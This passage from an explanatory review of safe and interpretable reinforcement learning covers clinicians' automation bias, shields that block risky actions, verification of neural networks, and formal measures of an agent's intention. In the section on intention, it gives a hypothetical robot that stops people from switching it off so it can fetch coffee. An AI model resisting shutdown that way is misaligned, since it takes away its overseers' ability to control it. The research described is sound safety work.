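A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same error without it. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which an AI system's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. The pathologist's final diagnosis matched the wrong prediction in 93 of the 120. The diagnosis made without the AI was also wrong in 81 of those 93 and right in the other 12. At most 39 of the 120 diagnoses were therefore right without the AI, and the AI's mistake overturned at least 30% of them.

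*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), another pathology experiment, found automation bias in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, but seemed to make the resulting errors worse. The doctors in the sepsis simulation were not under time pressure, whereas doctors in real intensive-care units often are.

Training doctors to use AI doesn't remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports a trial with 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six fictional cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. One group received error-free suggestions, and the other, whose suggestions contained clinically significant errors inserted by the researchers, did significantly worse.

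Doctors may keep a false belief they got from an AI system even after seeing what happens to patients. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system wrongly classified some fictional patients as highly responsive to a drug. Regardless of their general views on AI, most of the doctors gave those patients more doses and judged the drug more effective for them.

Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which doctors deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own judgement, especially if it came with an explanation. In the sepsis simulation, every doctor had to prescribe before seeing the advice. A hospital system that showed its recommendation as soon as the doctor opened the record might therefore get worse results than the 83%.

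### Weak advice in difficult sepsis cases

The most useful recent evidence on sepsis comes from *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026), which used a model whose errors arose naturally instead of being planted by researchers. For each patient, the model finds the 100 most similar past cases, works out what share died in hospital after each of 12 treatment plans, and recommends the plan with the lowest death rate. Scored on past records, the model did better than doctors overall, but not in some kinds of complex case.

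The researchers then gave six complex cases to 228 American critical-care doctors, and each doctor decided on four to six of them. Five specialists had rated every possible treatment from 1 (most likely to harm the patient) to 7 (most likely to help), and a decision counted as optimal if it had the top rating for that patient. Doctors made one decision without advice. For the others, they saw the model's single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid.

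| What the doctor saw | Optimal decisions | Optimal decisions if doctors had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
| One recommendation | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did much better than the recommendation alone would have. They also did better than doctors without advice, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077). Doctors made significantly better decisions with the single recommendation than with the list of options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less direct formats to encourage independent thinking.

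Many doctors adapted the advice, for example by accepting the model's plan for fluids but choosing a different one for vasopressors. When the recommendation was poor, doctors who chose a plan one step away from it made an optimal decision far more often than those who chose one further away. A few doctors wrote that the recommendation had made them reconsider the patient.

Doctors also showed automation bias. They chose the exact plan the model recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for doctors without advice, and the increase was about as large for poor recommendations as for good ones. The lists of options to avoid caused a different error. When a list wrongly included a good treatment, the share of doctors choosing a listed option fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

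In the simulation, moving part of the way towards the advice meant moving towards a dangerous dose. Here it often meant ending up at a good treatment, because a weak recommendation could still be close to a better one. Whether partial adoption helps depends on how wrong the advice is, which a doctor may not know. The study also counted how often doctors chose the best option. A doctor who misses it may still choose a reasonable one, so the percentages don't show how many decisions would have injured a patient.

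The single recommendation came with only a short note that it was based on what happened to 100 similar patients. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that its simplicity left doctors free to think about the patient, while the longer lists took effort to interpret. Explanations also take attention to read, so a detailed one could similarly distract doctors from the patient.

### What a doctor could check

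None of the explanations in these experiments fully described an intended course of treatment. In the simulation, the predicted change in the risk of death came closest because it concerned an outcome, but it did not describe how the patient would reach that outcome. A fuller explanation might forecast the patient's blood pressure over the next few hours, the total fluid given by evening and when the vasopressor would be reduced.

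Such a forecast could help a doctor spot an overdose, because doctors know roughly what noradrenaline does to blood pressure. If the system predicted a normal pressure after a dose that would raise it dangerously high, the doctor might see that the forecast was false, much as a blackjack player would with the agent that expected to reach 20. The monitor would also show within hours whether the forecast was right, but by then the patient would have received the drug.

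A forecast offers no such protection if doctors cannot judge it. In the antidepressant study, every top recommendation, including the wrong ones, came with a predicted 70% to 80% chance that the patient would still be taking the drug three months later. A psychiatrist has no quick way to check that figure for one patient, and wrong advice still made choices worse. The favourable forecast may even have made the advice more persuasive.

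Some designs come closer to explaining a plan. Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, showed 25 doctors several kinds of AI information about sepsis patients. In one display, the doctor selects a treatment plan and sees the predicted risk that the patient will need a second-line drug, along with how often doctors chose that plan for similar patients. Doctors can then compare the expected results of their own plan with those of another, as Yau and colleagues compared belief maps for two actions. The display still shows only one outcome, not the steps leading to it.

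## Shields: proving that dangerous actions are blocked, and explaining why

Doctors in the simulated ward would have let about one unsafe dose in six go ahead, even with explanations on the screen. Adding penalties to the reward did not remove the danger either. A shield is a separate component that calculates the risk of every action the policy could take and blocks those above a limit, regardless of what reward the policy expects from them or whether the user would have stopped them.

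### Calculating the risk of an action

Designers build a shield from a model of the environment and a safety rule, without using rewards. The model lists the states, the actions available in each, and the probability of every possible next state. The rule specifies the states that must never occur, such as a collision.

For each state and action, a program then calculates the lowest achievable risk. This is the probability of breaking the rule within the next *h* steps if the agent takes the action now and the safest available action at every later step:

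$$\text{risk}_h(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\min_b\, \text{risk}_{h-1}(s',b)$$

Here *P* is the model's probability of moving from state *s* to state *s′* after action *a*, and *b* is any action available in *s′*. A state that breaks the rule has a risk of 1, and every other state has a risk of 0 when no steps remain. The calculation works backwards from the bad states, much as Q-learning spreads value backwards from a goal. This is model checking, in which a program examines every possible behaviour of a model to see whether a stated property holds.

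Suppose a car is following a lorry and can brake, keep its speed or accelerate. If it accelerates, there is a 20% chance that the lorry slows down and a crash becomes unavoidable. Otherwise, the car reaches a state where the safest action has a 0.125 risk of a crash. The risk of accelerating is therefore 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. Suppose the same calculation gives 0.02 for keeping speed and 0.001 for braking. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks accelerating, and the policy chooses between the other two based on expected reward.

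If the threshold were 0.0005, the risks of all three actions would exceed it. In that case, shields commonly permit only the least risky action, here braking, even though its risk is above the threshold.

### A water tank and a maze

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields to reinforcement learning and allowed no risk. In one example, an agent learns to run a hot-water tank cheaply by opening and closing a valve. The tank holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. After each change, the valve must stay as it is for at least three seconds.

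The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and fill it. It also opens the valve when the level gets too low and keeps it open until the tank holds at least 4 litres, because with only 3 litres, closing the valve for three seconds could empty the tank. The program derived the limits of 93 and 4 litres by planning ahead, so nobody had to write them into the rule.

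A shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of permitted actions, or after, by replacing any unsafe action it chooses. The second kind can even be added to a policy that has finished training. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that a policy trained with such a shield may still prefer unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

Most real tasks have no risk-free action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) therefore compares each action's risk with that of the safest one. Its shield might, for example, allow any action up to ten times as risky as the safest. For the car, the limit would then be 0.01, so the shield would also block keeping speed. In a state where even the safest action had a risk of 0.2, the limit would be 2, which is above any possible risk, so the shield would block nothing.

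One test of a shield used Pac-Man, with a model of the ghosts' movements that a program had learned by watching them. The shield looked only ten steps ahead to keep the calculation manageable. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84%. In a larger maze with three ghosts, it raised the share from 1% to 7%, and with four ghosts the agent won no games with or without the shield. Ten steps were too few to stop the ghosts from surrounding the player.

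### What the proof covers

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, whatever the agent has learned, their zero-risk shield keeps the system from ever breaking the rule and always leaves at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the model could then lead to a violation, whatever the agent did next.

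Both properties depend on the model being right. If the real environment does something the model rules out, the shield still counts as correct, because the proof only requires it to work in environments that fit the model. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to drive on a simulated three-lane highway behind a shield that allowed no risk of collision. The agent still crashed a few times because the model did not match the simulator exactly.

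Some recent tools reduce the work of building a model. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes software that generates the model from a grid game with a single command, so the user doesn't have to write or even inspect it. This is reasonable for a game, whose rules are already code, but there is no such code for a road or a patient. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns the model from data and gives each probability as a range. A cautious shield assumes the worst value in each range, which protects against errors in the estimates but not against a state or an effect that the model leaves out.

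The rule also has to be complete. A shield that kept the CoinRun agent away from monsters and lava would let it run past the coin every time, and the proof would still hold.

Finally, the shield needs accurate sensing, because it looks up the state that the sensors report. If they report an obstacle at 12 metres when it is at 8, the shield permits actions that are safe at 12 metres but may be unsafe at 8.

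### Why a limit on each action doesn't limit the total

With a threshold above zero, users can easily misunderstand what the shield guarantees. Suppose that keeping speed behind the lorry carries a 0.019 probability of a crash in the next second and otherwise leaves the car in the same situation. The calculated risk is about 0.02 every time, because the calculation assumes that the car will brake from then on. But a car that keeps its speed for 20 seconds crashes with a probability of 1 − 0.981²⁰, or about 0.32, which is higher than the 0.3 risk for which the shield blocked accelerating.

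Jansen and colleagues acknowledged this problem and described a stricter calculation that assumes the worst later choices instead of the best. This calculation gives a guarantee, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proved that no shield design avoids the trade-off entirely. For example, a coin flip might send an agent into one of two rooms, each with a safe exit and a fatal one, under a rule that allows a 50% total risk of death. An agent that would take the fatal exit in only one of the rooms satisfies the rule, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die. When an agent in the left room heads for the fatal exit, the shield cannot determine what it would have done in the right one. Blocking it may interfere with an acceptable agent, but a shield that never interferes with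 acceptable agents also lets the agent that would take both fatal exits die. The trade-off disappears only when the rule allows no risk.

Heck and colleagues also built shields that do keep the total risk under the limit. One begins by permitting only the safest actions, records the actions the agent tries, and after each episode permits more of those actions if the total risk stays acceptable. It was much less restrictive than other shields with the same guarantee, but it may need a very long record of past choices.

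### Verifying the network itself

A shield works without any analysis of the policy's neural network, which is an advantage when the network is large. Researchers can also try to prove properties of the network itself. In the simplest case, which covers a single decision, they choose a set of inputs, such as every sensor reading within a metre of the true distance, and prove that none of them makes the network choose a forbidden action.

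Take a tiny network that receives a distance *d* between 4 and 6 metres. It has two internal units, with values *d* − 3 and 7 − *d*, and it accelerates only if their sum is greater than 5.5. Each unit lies between 1 and 3, so a program that bounds them separately can conclude only that the sum is at most 6, which proves nothing. If it splits the range at 5 metres, one unit is at most 2 and the other at most 3 in each half. The sum is then at most 5, so the network never accelerates in this range. (In fact the sum is always 4, but the program doesn't need to discover that.)

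Practical tools work in a similar way, with better bounds. In the worst case, the number of pieces grows exponentially with the size of the network. Tool builders compare their programs in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 regular benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) again compares tools by speed and by the scale of problem they can handle.

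Policies trained by reinforcement learning are near the small end of that scale. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) compared tools on simple networks for tasks such as cart-pole, Lunar Lander and avoiding aircraft collisions. The tools checked whether sensor noise could change a single decision for the worse. Other tools try to map all the inputs that lead to an unsafe action. On one collision-avoidance network, an exact map took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate method found about 90% of the unsafe region in 0.3 seconds. In Lunar Lander, the approximate methods found only 75% to 77% of the unsafe region.

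Proving that every decision is acceptable on its own does not prove that a sequence of them is safe. *Vancomycert* (2026), which describes a certified drug-dosing system, makes this point about tools that check a network in isolation. To cover a whole sequence, a program has to combine the network with a model of its environment. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) explains the usual method. The program starts with a set of possible states, works out every action the network could choose from them and every state that could follow, and repeats. If no unsafe state ever appears in these sets, the controller is safe in the model. The program deliberately overestimates the sets so that it misses no reachable state, but the excess builds up with each step, so a safe controller can fail the test.

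Marzari and colleagues found no standard benchmarks for this kind of proof. They also list policies with memory, like the Sokoban agent, and Transformers, the type of network behind language models, as open problems. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the rate of violations for networks with memory, which doesn't prove that they are safe. In a cooperative task, the estimated rate was about 1.2% on a small grid and 1.7% on a larger one, although the agents had done well in training.

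### Explaining what a shield blocks

A shield usually takes the form of a large table, which shows that an action is blocked but not why. For the most complicated highway scenario in the study by Rieder and colleagues, the table had 232,216 entries. They replaced it with small decision trees that a person can consult one at a time, starting with a tree that sorts states into four categories:

- **Safe:** every action has a risk at or below the threshold.
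- **Critical:** some actions are below the threshold and others are above it.
- **Dangerous:** nothing has gone wrong yet, but every action is above the threshold.
- **Unsafe:** the agent has already broken the rule.

The car behind the lorry is in a critical state because accelerating is its only action above 0.05. An action that takes an agent from a critical state to a dangerous one removes its safe way out, so recommending that action would be harmful advice.

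Rieder and colleagues illustrate the system with a car at position 3 and an object at position 7. An operator asks why the car may not keep its speed. The first tree shows that the state is critical because the object is between 3 and 10 metres away. A second tree, for such states, shows that braking is the only permitted action because the distance is less than 5 metres. If the operator wants more detail, the program draws the likely consequences of keeping speed. The car would be at position 5 a moment later, and would collide with the object within two steps even if it then braked.

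This last drawing is a case-based explanation, because it concerns one action in one state. The program collects the most probable sequences of events that end in a violation until their combined probability passes the threshold. In Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice without falling into a hole, the drawing for one blocked move shows sequences with a total probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. The drawing shows how the agent could fall in, but it doesn't explain why the threshold is 0.075.

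The trees classify every state exactly as the shield does, so they are more faithful than the trees that VIPER copies from neural networks. But they explain only the shield. If the shield permits three actions and the agent picks one, the trees don't show why it chose that one.

Rieder and colleagues measured how understandable the explanations were by counting the nodes in each tree, both tests and final answers. The table compares the shield's lookup table, a single tree for the whole shield, and their two kinds of tree. TaxiNet is a simulated aircraft that has to stay near the centre line while taxiing.

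| Scenario | Entries in the shield | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the tree of categories | Average nodes in a tree of actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| TaxiNet, first version | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
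| TaxiNet, second version | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Trees are far smaller than lookup tables in every scenario, but splitting a single tree into levels helps less consistently. Someone reading the tree of categories and one average tree of actions sees fewer nodes than in the single tree in only three of the six scenarios. The reduction is large when the car can change speed, from 555 nodes to 102 in the hardest case. (The appendix gives slightly different sizes for these two trees, just under 70 and 36 nodes.) Some trees of actions are also much larger than average. With two lanes and variable speed, one had 81 nodes while the others stayed small.

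The small trees depend on concepts that people supplied, such as the distance to the nearest hole or the gap left if the car braked now. In the hardest scenario, the trees grew because no supplied concept covered some special cases, such as moving into the right-hand lane and braking just in time. Rieder and colleagues say that adding such a concept would shrink the trees drastically but would take more detailed knowledge of the task. A SCoBot's tree is also limited by the concepts people supply.

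They did not test the trees on users and leave that for future work. A developer with enough time could probably follow a tree of 57 nodes, but nobody has shown that a driver could use one while the car is moving. The trees could also mislead users. They are exact copies of a shield built on a slightly wrong model, so before the crashes on the three-lane highway they may have labelled the action that led to the crash as safe and given a clear reason for it.

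### Explaining an agent together with its risk

*xSRL*, by Shefin, Le and colleagues (2025), explains the agent instead of the shield. It trains two extra networks for a finished policy, one to estimate future reward and the other to estimate the future cost of breaking safety constraints. The second estimate is based on the agent continuing with its own policy, whereas a shield's estimate is based on the agent acting as safely as possible from the next step on. For a car that always keeps its speed behind the lorry, the shield's estimate is 0.02 every second, although the car actually faces a 32% risk. An accurate estimate of the kind used in xSRL would be much closer to 32%, but a trained network's estimate is not guaranteed to be accurate.

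The system presents the estimates on a graph. A program groups similar states, describes each group in English using concepts that people supplied, and draws arrows for the agent's actions, with their probabilities. The graph shows each group's estimated reward and risk. If the agent has a separate safety policy that can override its main one, the arrows also show which policy chose the action.

Developers can use the graph to look for weaknesses. Shefin and colleagues trained an agent to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, found the groups of states with the highest estimated risk, and forced the agent to take harmful actions there. Attacking at a 50% rate reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. They then repaired the agent without retraining it by letting a safety policy take over whenever the estimated risk passed a threshold. They also call this a shield, but it isn't proven to block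 dangerous actions, because a network estimates the risk.

The graphs were only moderately faithful. They correctly predicted the agent's action 63.4% of the time without an attack, 42.8% under attack, and 31.7% to 34.3% for three agents with safety repairs. The normalised error in the risk estimates ranged from 33.2% to 62.8%. The paper's introduction reports an error below 33.5%, but this holds for only one of the five agents.

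In their user study, Shefin and colleagues divided 270 people among nine conditions, combining three kinds of explanation with three ways of repairing the agent. Participants saw the reward and risk estimates alone, the graph alone, or both together, which is the full xSRL system. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a risky state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely, and they chose which of two agents was safer.

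| Explanation | Correct answers, unrepaired agent | Correct answers, repaired agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates alone | 48.1% | 68.9% | 70% |
| Graph alone | 60.4% | 73.7% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60.4% | 77.4% | 81% |

The last column averages the results for the three repairs. Adding risk estimates to the graph helped slightly with the repaired agents but made no difference for the unrepaired agent, which is the one a user most needs to recognise as dangerous. For one of the repaired agents, the paper reports 78.9% for xSRL and 40.2% for the graph alone. The 40.2% is probably a misprint that makes the benefit look much larger than it was, because the paper's average of 73.7% would require about 68%.

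The choice between agents is also weak evidence that people understood the explanations. Everyone had watched videos in which the unrepaired agent failed under attack and the repaired one succeeded, so they could have chosen correctly from the videos alone. Every group also received an explanation, so there was no videos-only group for comparison.

### The gap between a proof and an explanation

For the sepsis policy, a shield could do better than the 30-point penalty. Each of the four hazards that Festor and colleagues listed combines a patient's condition with a dose, so a program could check the patient's measurements and block every such dose. This would eliminate the 18,929 hazardous recommendations that remained after retraining. The shield would not block dangers that were not on the list.

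A proof can also be correct and still mean little to the person who relies on it. A doctor told that a dose has a calculated risk below 0.05 would need to know which outcomes count as harm, what period the calculation covers, and that it assumes the safest possible treatment afterwards. The doctor may also care about things the rule doesn't cover, such as whether the patient would want the treatment.

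An explanation can reveal a problem that nobody wrote a rule for. No safety rule for Pong would have mentioned the opponent's paddle, and people found the problem by reading a decision tree. But the explanation has to describe what the agent does or expects. The risk estimates in xSRL cover only the constraints its designers specified, so they miss other dangers, as a shield does. xSRL's graph might reveal them, since it shows where the agent goes.

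Explaining some of an agent's decisions doesn't show that its other decisions are safe. A doctor could read sensible reasons for a thousand doses and then receive a lethal recommendation. A proof covers every state in the model, including states nobody would think to examine.

Each method can inform the other. Some verification programs return a specific input on which the network fails, and a person can study that case like any other mistake. Someone who notices a worrying pattern can also turn it into a rule for a shield to enforce, but the rule can refer only to what the model contains. A shield built on the AI Clinician's 750 states, for example, could not forbid the sudden changes in vasopressor dose that worried Habli and colleagues. Adding the five possible levels of the previous dose to the model would turn 750 states into 3,750. The developers would then have to estimate the new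 probabilities from the same 17,083 admissions, with about a fifth as much data for each state.

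## A traffic collision: measuring intention by model checking

If a self-driving car hits someone despite its safeguards, investigators will want to know whether its policy was heading for the collision or merely failed to prevent it. To answer that, they need to distinguish expecting an outcome from intending it.

A driver who leaves for work at five in the morning expects the engine to wake the neighbours, but doesn't drive in order to wake them. A belief map, which records the future states an agent expects to visit, would give high values to both waking the neighbours and arriving at work. One way to tell which outcome the driver intends is to imagine that each was going to happen anyway. The driver would still set off if roadworks were certain to wake the neighbours, but would stay in bed if the day's work were already done.

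### A definition of intention

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this test into a formal definition. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome if some other action would be just as good for it once that action was guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In symbols, the agent follows policy π, and there is an alternative policy π̂ for which

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

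The left side is the total utility (how much the agent values what happens) that the agent expects from its own policy. The right side is the total utility it expects from the alternative when the outcomes *Y* are fixed at the values they would have had under π. *W* is the set of circumstances in which they are fixed.

Suppose the driver values getting the work done at 10 and the neighbours' lost sleep at −1. Driving is then worth 9 and staying at home is worth 0. If the neighbours were going to wake up regardless, staying at home would be worth −1 and the driver would still drive, so the driver does not intend to wake them. If the work were going to get done regardless, staying at home would be worth 10 and the driver would stay, so the driver does intend to get the work done.

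The definition also requires *Y* and *W* to be as small as possible, so that side effects are excluded. Ward and colleagues give the example of a woman who donates to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to pay less tax, and who would keep the money if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three together, but she doesn't intend to receive the charity's newsletter that comes with the donation.

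The steps towards a goal do count as intended. If a robot has to stop people from switching it off in order to fetch coffee, it intends to stop them, because it wouldn't do so if it were certain to stay on. Intention also depends on what the agent believes. Suppose a man driving to murder his uncle accidentally runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. The man did not intend this death, even though he wanted his uncle dead.

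This definition covers what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and includes almost certain side effects, such as the deaths of passengers when someone blows up a plane for the insurance money. The distinction matters for harmful advice because a policy can injure people as a side effect without directly intending to.

### Testing intention by changing the outcome

Nobody can read a utility function off most trained networks, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention. An observer holds an outcome fixed and checks whether the agent changes its policy. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent chooses the best policy after every possible change to its environment and changes its usual policy only when it gains from the change. Few trained agents meet the first condition exactly.

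They applied the test to the CoinRun agent that had learned to run right. A coin directly in front of it did not change its policy, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course, which suggests it intended to get the coin.

The test can mislead when fixing an outcome also changes something else. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Atrey and colleagues described the same problem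 in Atari games as a "fat-hand" intervention.

### Scope of agency and the intention quotient

In *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023) start from an event that has happened, such as a collision, and ask how close the agent's policy came to the policy most likely to cause it. Their method does not use a utility function. They want to distinguish intentional harm from negligence and accident, since manufacturers might reasonably face stricter liability for intentional harm.

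The method needs a model of the environment and the agent's policy. A model checker, the kind of program that calculates risks for a shield, works out three probabilities of the event from each state: the highest that any policy could achieve, the lowest, and the agent's own. The difference between the highest and the lowest is the scope of agency, σ, and the agent's place between them is the intention quotient, ρ:

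$$\sigma(s) = P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s), \qquad \rho(s) = \frac{P_{\text{agent}}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}{P_{\max}(s) - P_{\min}(s)}$$

Suppose a car could make the probability of a collision as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.9. If its policy leads to a probability of 0.2, its quotient is 0.1/0.8 = 0.125, close to the value for the safest possible driving. If its policy leads to 0.8, the quotient is 0.7/0.8 = 0.875.

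If the probability of a collision can range only from 0.10 to 0.12, a car at 0.118 has a quotient of 0.9. But its choices could change this probability by at most 0.02, and a small error in the model or the car's sensors could explain the difference, so the high quotient is weak evidence of intention.

To judge a whole drive, Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope over all the states and weight each state's quotient by its scope. Suppose a drive has three states. In the first two the scope is 0.02 and the quotient is 1, and in the third the scope is 0.8 and the quotient is 0.2. The plain average of the quotients is 0.73, which looks bad for the car, but the weighted average is 0.24 because the car behaved well in the only state where its choice mattered much.

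In the collision study, a quotient of at least 0.75 counts as evidence of intention, and one of 0.25 or less counts as evidence against it. Both verdicts require an average scope of at least 0.5. In all other cases, the evidence is considered insufficient.

### A pedestrian, a parked truck and a slippery road

The case study is a simulated accident. A car on a slippery road approaches a crosswalk, its view blocked by a parked truck, and hits a pedestrian who is crossing. At each step, the car can brake, accelerate or coast, and its top speed is 5 metres a second. Braking usually slows the car by 1 or 2 metres a second, but may have no effect on the slippery stretch. The pedestrian moves at random, but tends to use the crosswalk and stay out of the car's way. The model has about 120,000 states.

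On the recorded drive, the car's quotient was 0.73 and its scope was 0.18. Its behaviour was close to the most dangerous possible, but it had little control over the outcome, so the evidence was insufficient.

The researchers then generated counterfactual versions of the accident by varying where the slippery stretch began and ended, how slippery it was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. They added these five at a time and recalculated the averages.

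| Scenarios, including the original | Intention quotient | Scope of agency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.78 | 0.33 |
| 11 | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| 21 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

With 21 scenarios, both numbers reached their thresholds, which counted as evidence that the car intended to hit the pedestrian. The calculation took about five minutes on an ordinary computer.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues also tested two other policies on the same accident. One had a quotient of 0.14 after 26 scenarios, which is evidence against intention. The other was still at 0.53 after 100 scenarios, the researchers' limit, so the test gave no verdict. The three policies had been almost impossible to tell apart on the original drive. The paper does not describe the goals the policies were built for, so readers cannot check the verdicts against them.

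The result also depends on several choices by the investigators, including which policies to compare. The safest policy would be never to move, so Cano Córdoba and colleagues excluded policies that stop the car when no pedestrian is within 15 metres. That is reasonable, but such choices can change the result considerably. If the permitted policies have collision probabilities from 0.10 to 0.12 and the car's is 0.11, its quotient is 0.5. Allowing a policy that keeps the car parked, with no risk, would raise the quotient to 0.11/0.12, or 0.92, although the car drives exactly as before.

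The choice of conditions also matters. A dry road and a clear view give the car more control, so including many such scenarios raises the average scope and makes a verdict easier to reach. The scope here only just reached 0.5, and the program stops adding scenarios as soon as it can give a verdict. Every counterfactual scenario also has to end in a collision, so the analysis excludes drives in which the car missed the pedestrian.

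The collision also needs a careful definition. The paper's formula counts a collision when the pedestrian is within 5 metres of the car along the road *or* across it, which includes someone directly ahead but 50 metres away. The "or" is probably a misprint for "and", but even with "and", the formula seems to count some near misses as collisions.

### Estimating intentions from observed behaviour

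An investigator may have neither the car's policy nor a model of its environment. In *Policy Graphs and Intention*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2025) estimate both from recordings of an agent's behavior. Their program translates each recorded state into statements people understand, such as "holding a dish". It then counts how often each state occurs, what the agent does there and which state comes next. The result is a policy graph, in which points represent states and arrows represent actions, labeled with their probabilities.

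People then propose what the agent might want. A "desire" here is a set of states together with an action to perform in them, such as facing the serving counter with soup in hand and delivering it. The agent's intention to fulfil desire *d* from state *s* is the probability that it will eventually do so:

$$I_d(s) = \sum_{\text{paths from } s \text{ to } S_d} P(\text{path}) \times P(a_d \mid \text{last state of the path})$$

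Here *S*<sub>d</sub> is the set of states and *a*<sub>d</sub> is the action. Suppose an agent with a dish beside a full pot takes the soup 80% of the time and otherwise leaves and never returns. If it delivers the soup 90% of the time after taking it, its intention to serve is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72.

Users set a commitment threshold, the lowest probability of fulfilling a desire at which they are willing to say that the agent intends to fulfil it. Two measures then describe how well the proposed desires explain the agent's behaviour. The attributed intention probability is the share of time the agent spends in states above the threshold. The expected intention is the average probability, in those states, that the agent will fulfil the desire. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues treat the first as a measure of how interpretable the behaviour is and the second as a measure of how reliable the explanations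 are.

Suppose that in 100 observed moments the intention value is 0.9 in 40, 0.6 in 20 and 0.1 in 40. With a threshold of 0.5, the graph explains 60% of the agent's time with a reliability of 0.8. Raising the threshold to 0.8 increases the reliability to 0.9 but reduces the share of time explained to 40%.

### Policy graphs in a kitchen

The researchers tested the method on pairs of agents that cook onion soup in the game Overcooked-AI, using 1,500 recorded episodes for each graph. They proposed three kinds of desire: putting the first onion in a pot, adding more onions and serving soup.

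With a threshold of 0.5, the best result came from a kitchen where a counter separates the two agents. According to *Intention-aware policy graphs*, an earlier and longer paper by the same group, the agent on the side with the pots had an attributed intention 77% of the time and fulfilled it with 91% certainty. The agent on the other side had none, because it could only pass onions and dishes across, and this was not listed as a desire. In a smaller kitchen, agents that specialised in serving had an attributed intention only about 15% of the time.

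High reliability alone can be misleading. An agent that moved at random also seemed to fulfil its intentions reliably, but it had intentions less than 0.1% of the time, in the few states where random moves happen to end in success.

In one example, a user asks what an agent wants while it stands with a dish in front of a finished pot. The answer is that it intends to serve, with a probability of 0.505. The program can also list the steps, which are to take the soup, move right, move down and deliver it. The probability is low because the agent's partner may also be fetching a dish, in which case the agent often leaves the serving to the partner. The threshold was 0.5, and with a threshold of 0.51 the user would have got no answer.

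The earlier paper checked how much of an agent's behaviour each graph captures by using the graph as a policy and letting it play. In the divided kitchen, one agent and its partner scored 108 points on average. Graphs of that agent built from the two simplest descriptions of the state scored nothing, while graphs that also recorded the partner's location did about as well as the original agent. The measures of interpretability and reliability hardly differed between the four descriptions, so a graph can do well on both measures while missing something essential to how the agent plays.

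The graphs did help to find a fault. A chart of the same agent's intentions over one episode showed a long stretch in which it was close to serving soup but never did. It was holding soup and kept trying to pick up an onion from the counter, in a situation that had never come up in the recordings. The researchers suspect it had learned to keep the counter clear but had never needed to do so with its hands full.

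### Policy graphs on real roads

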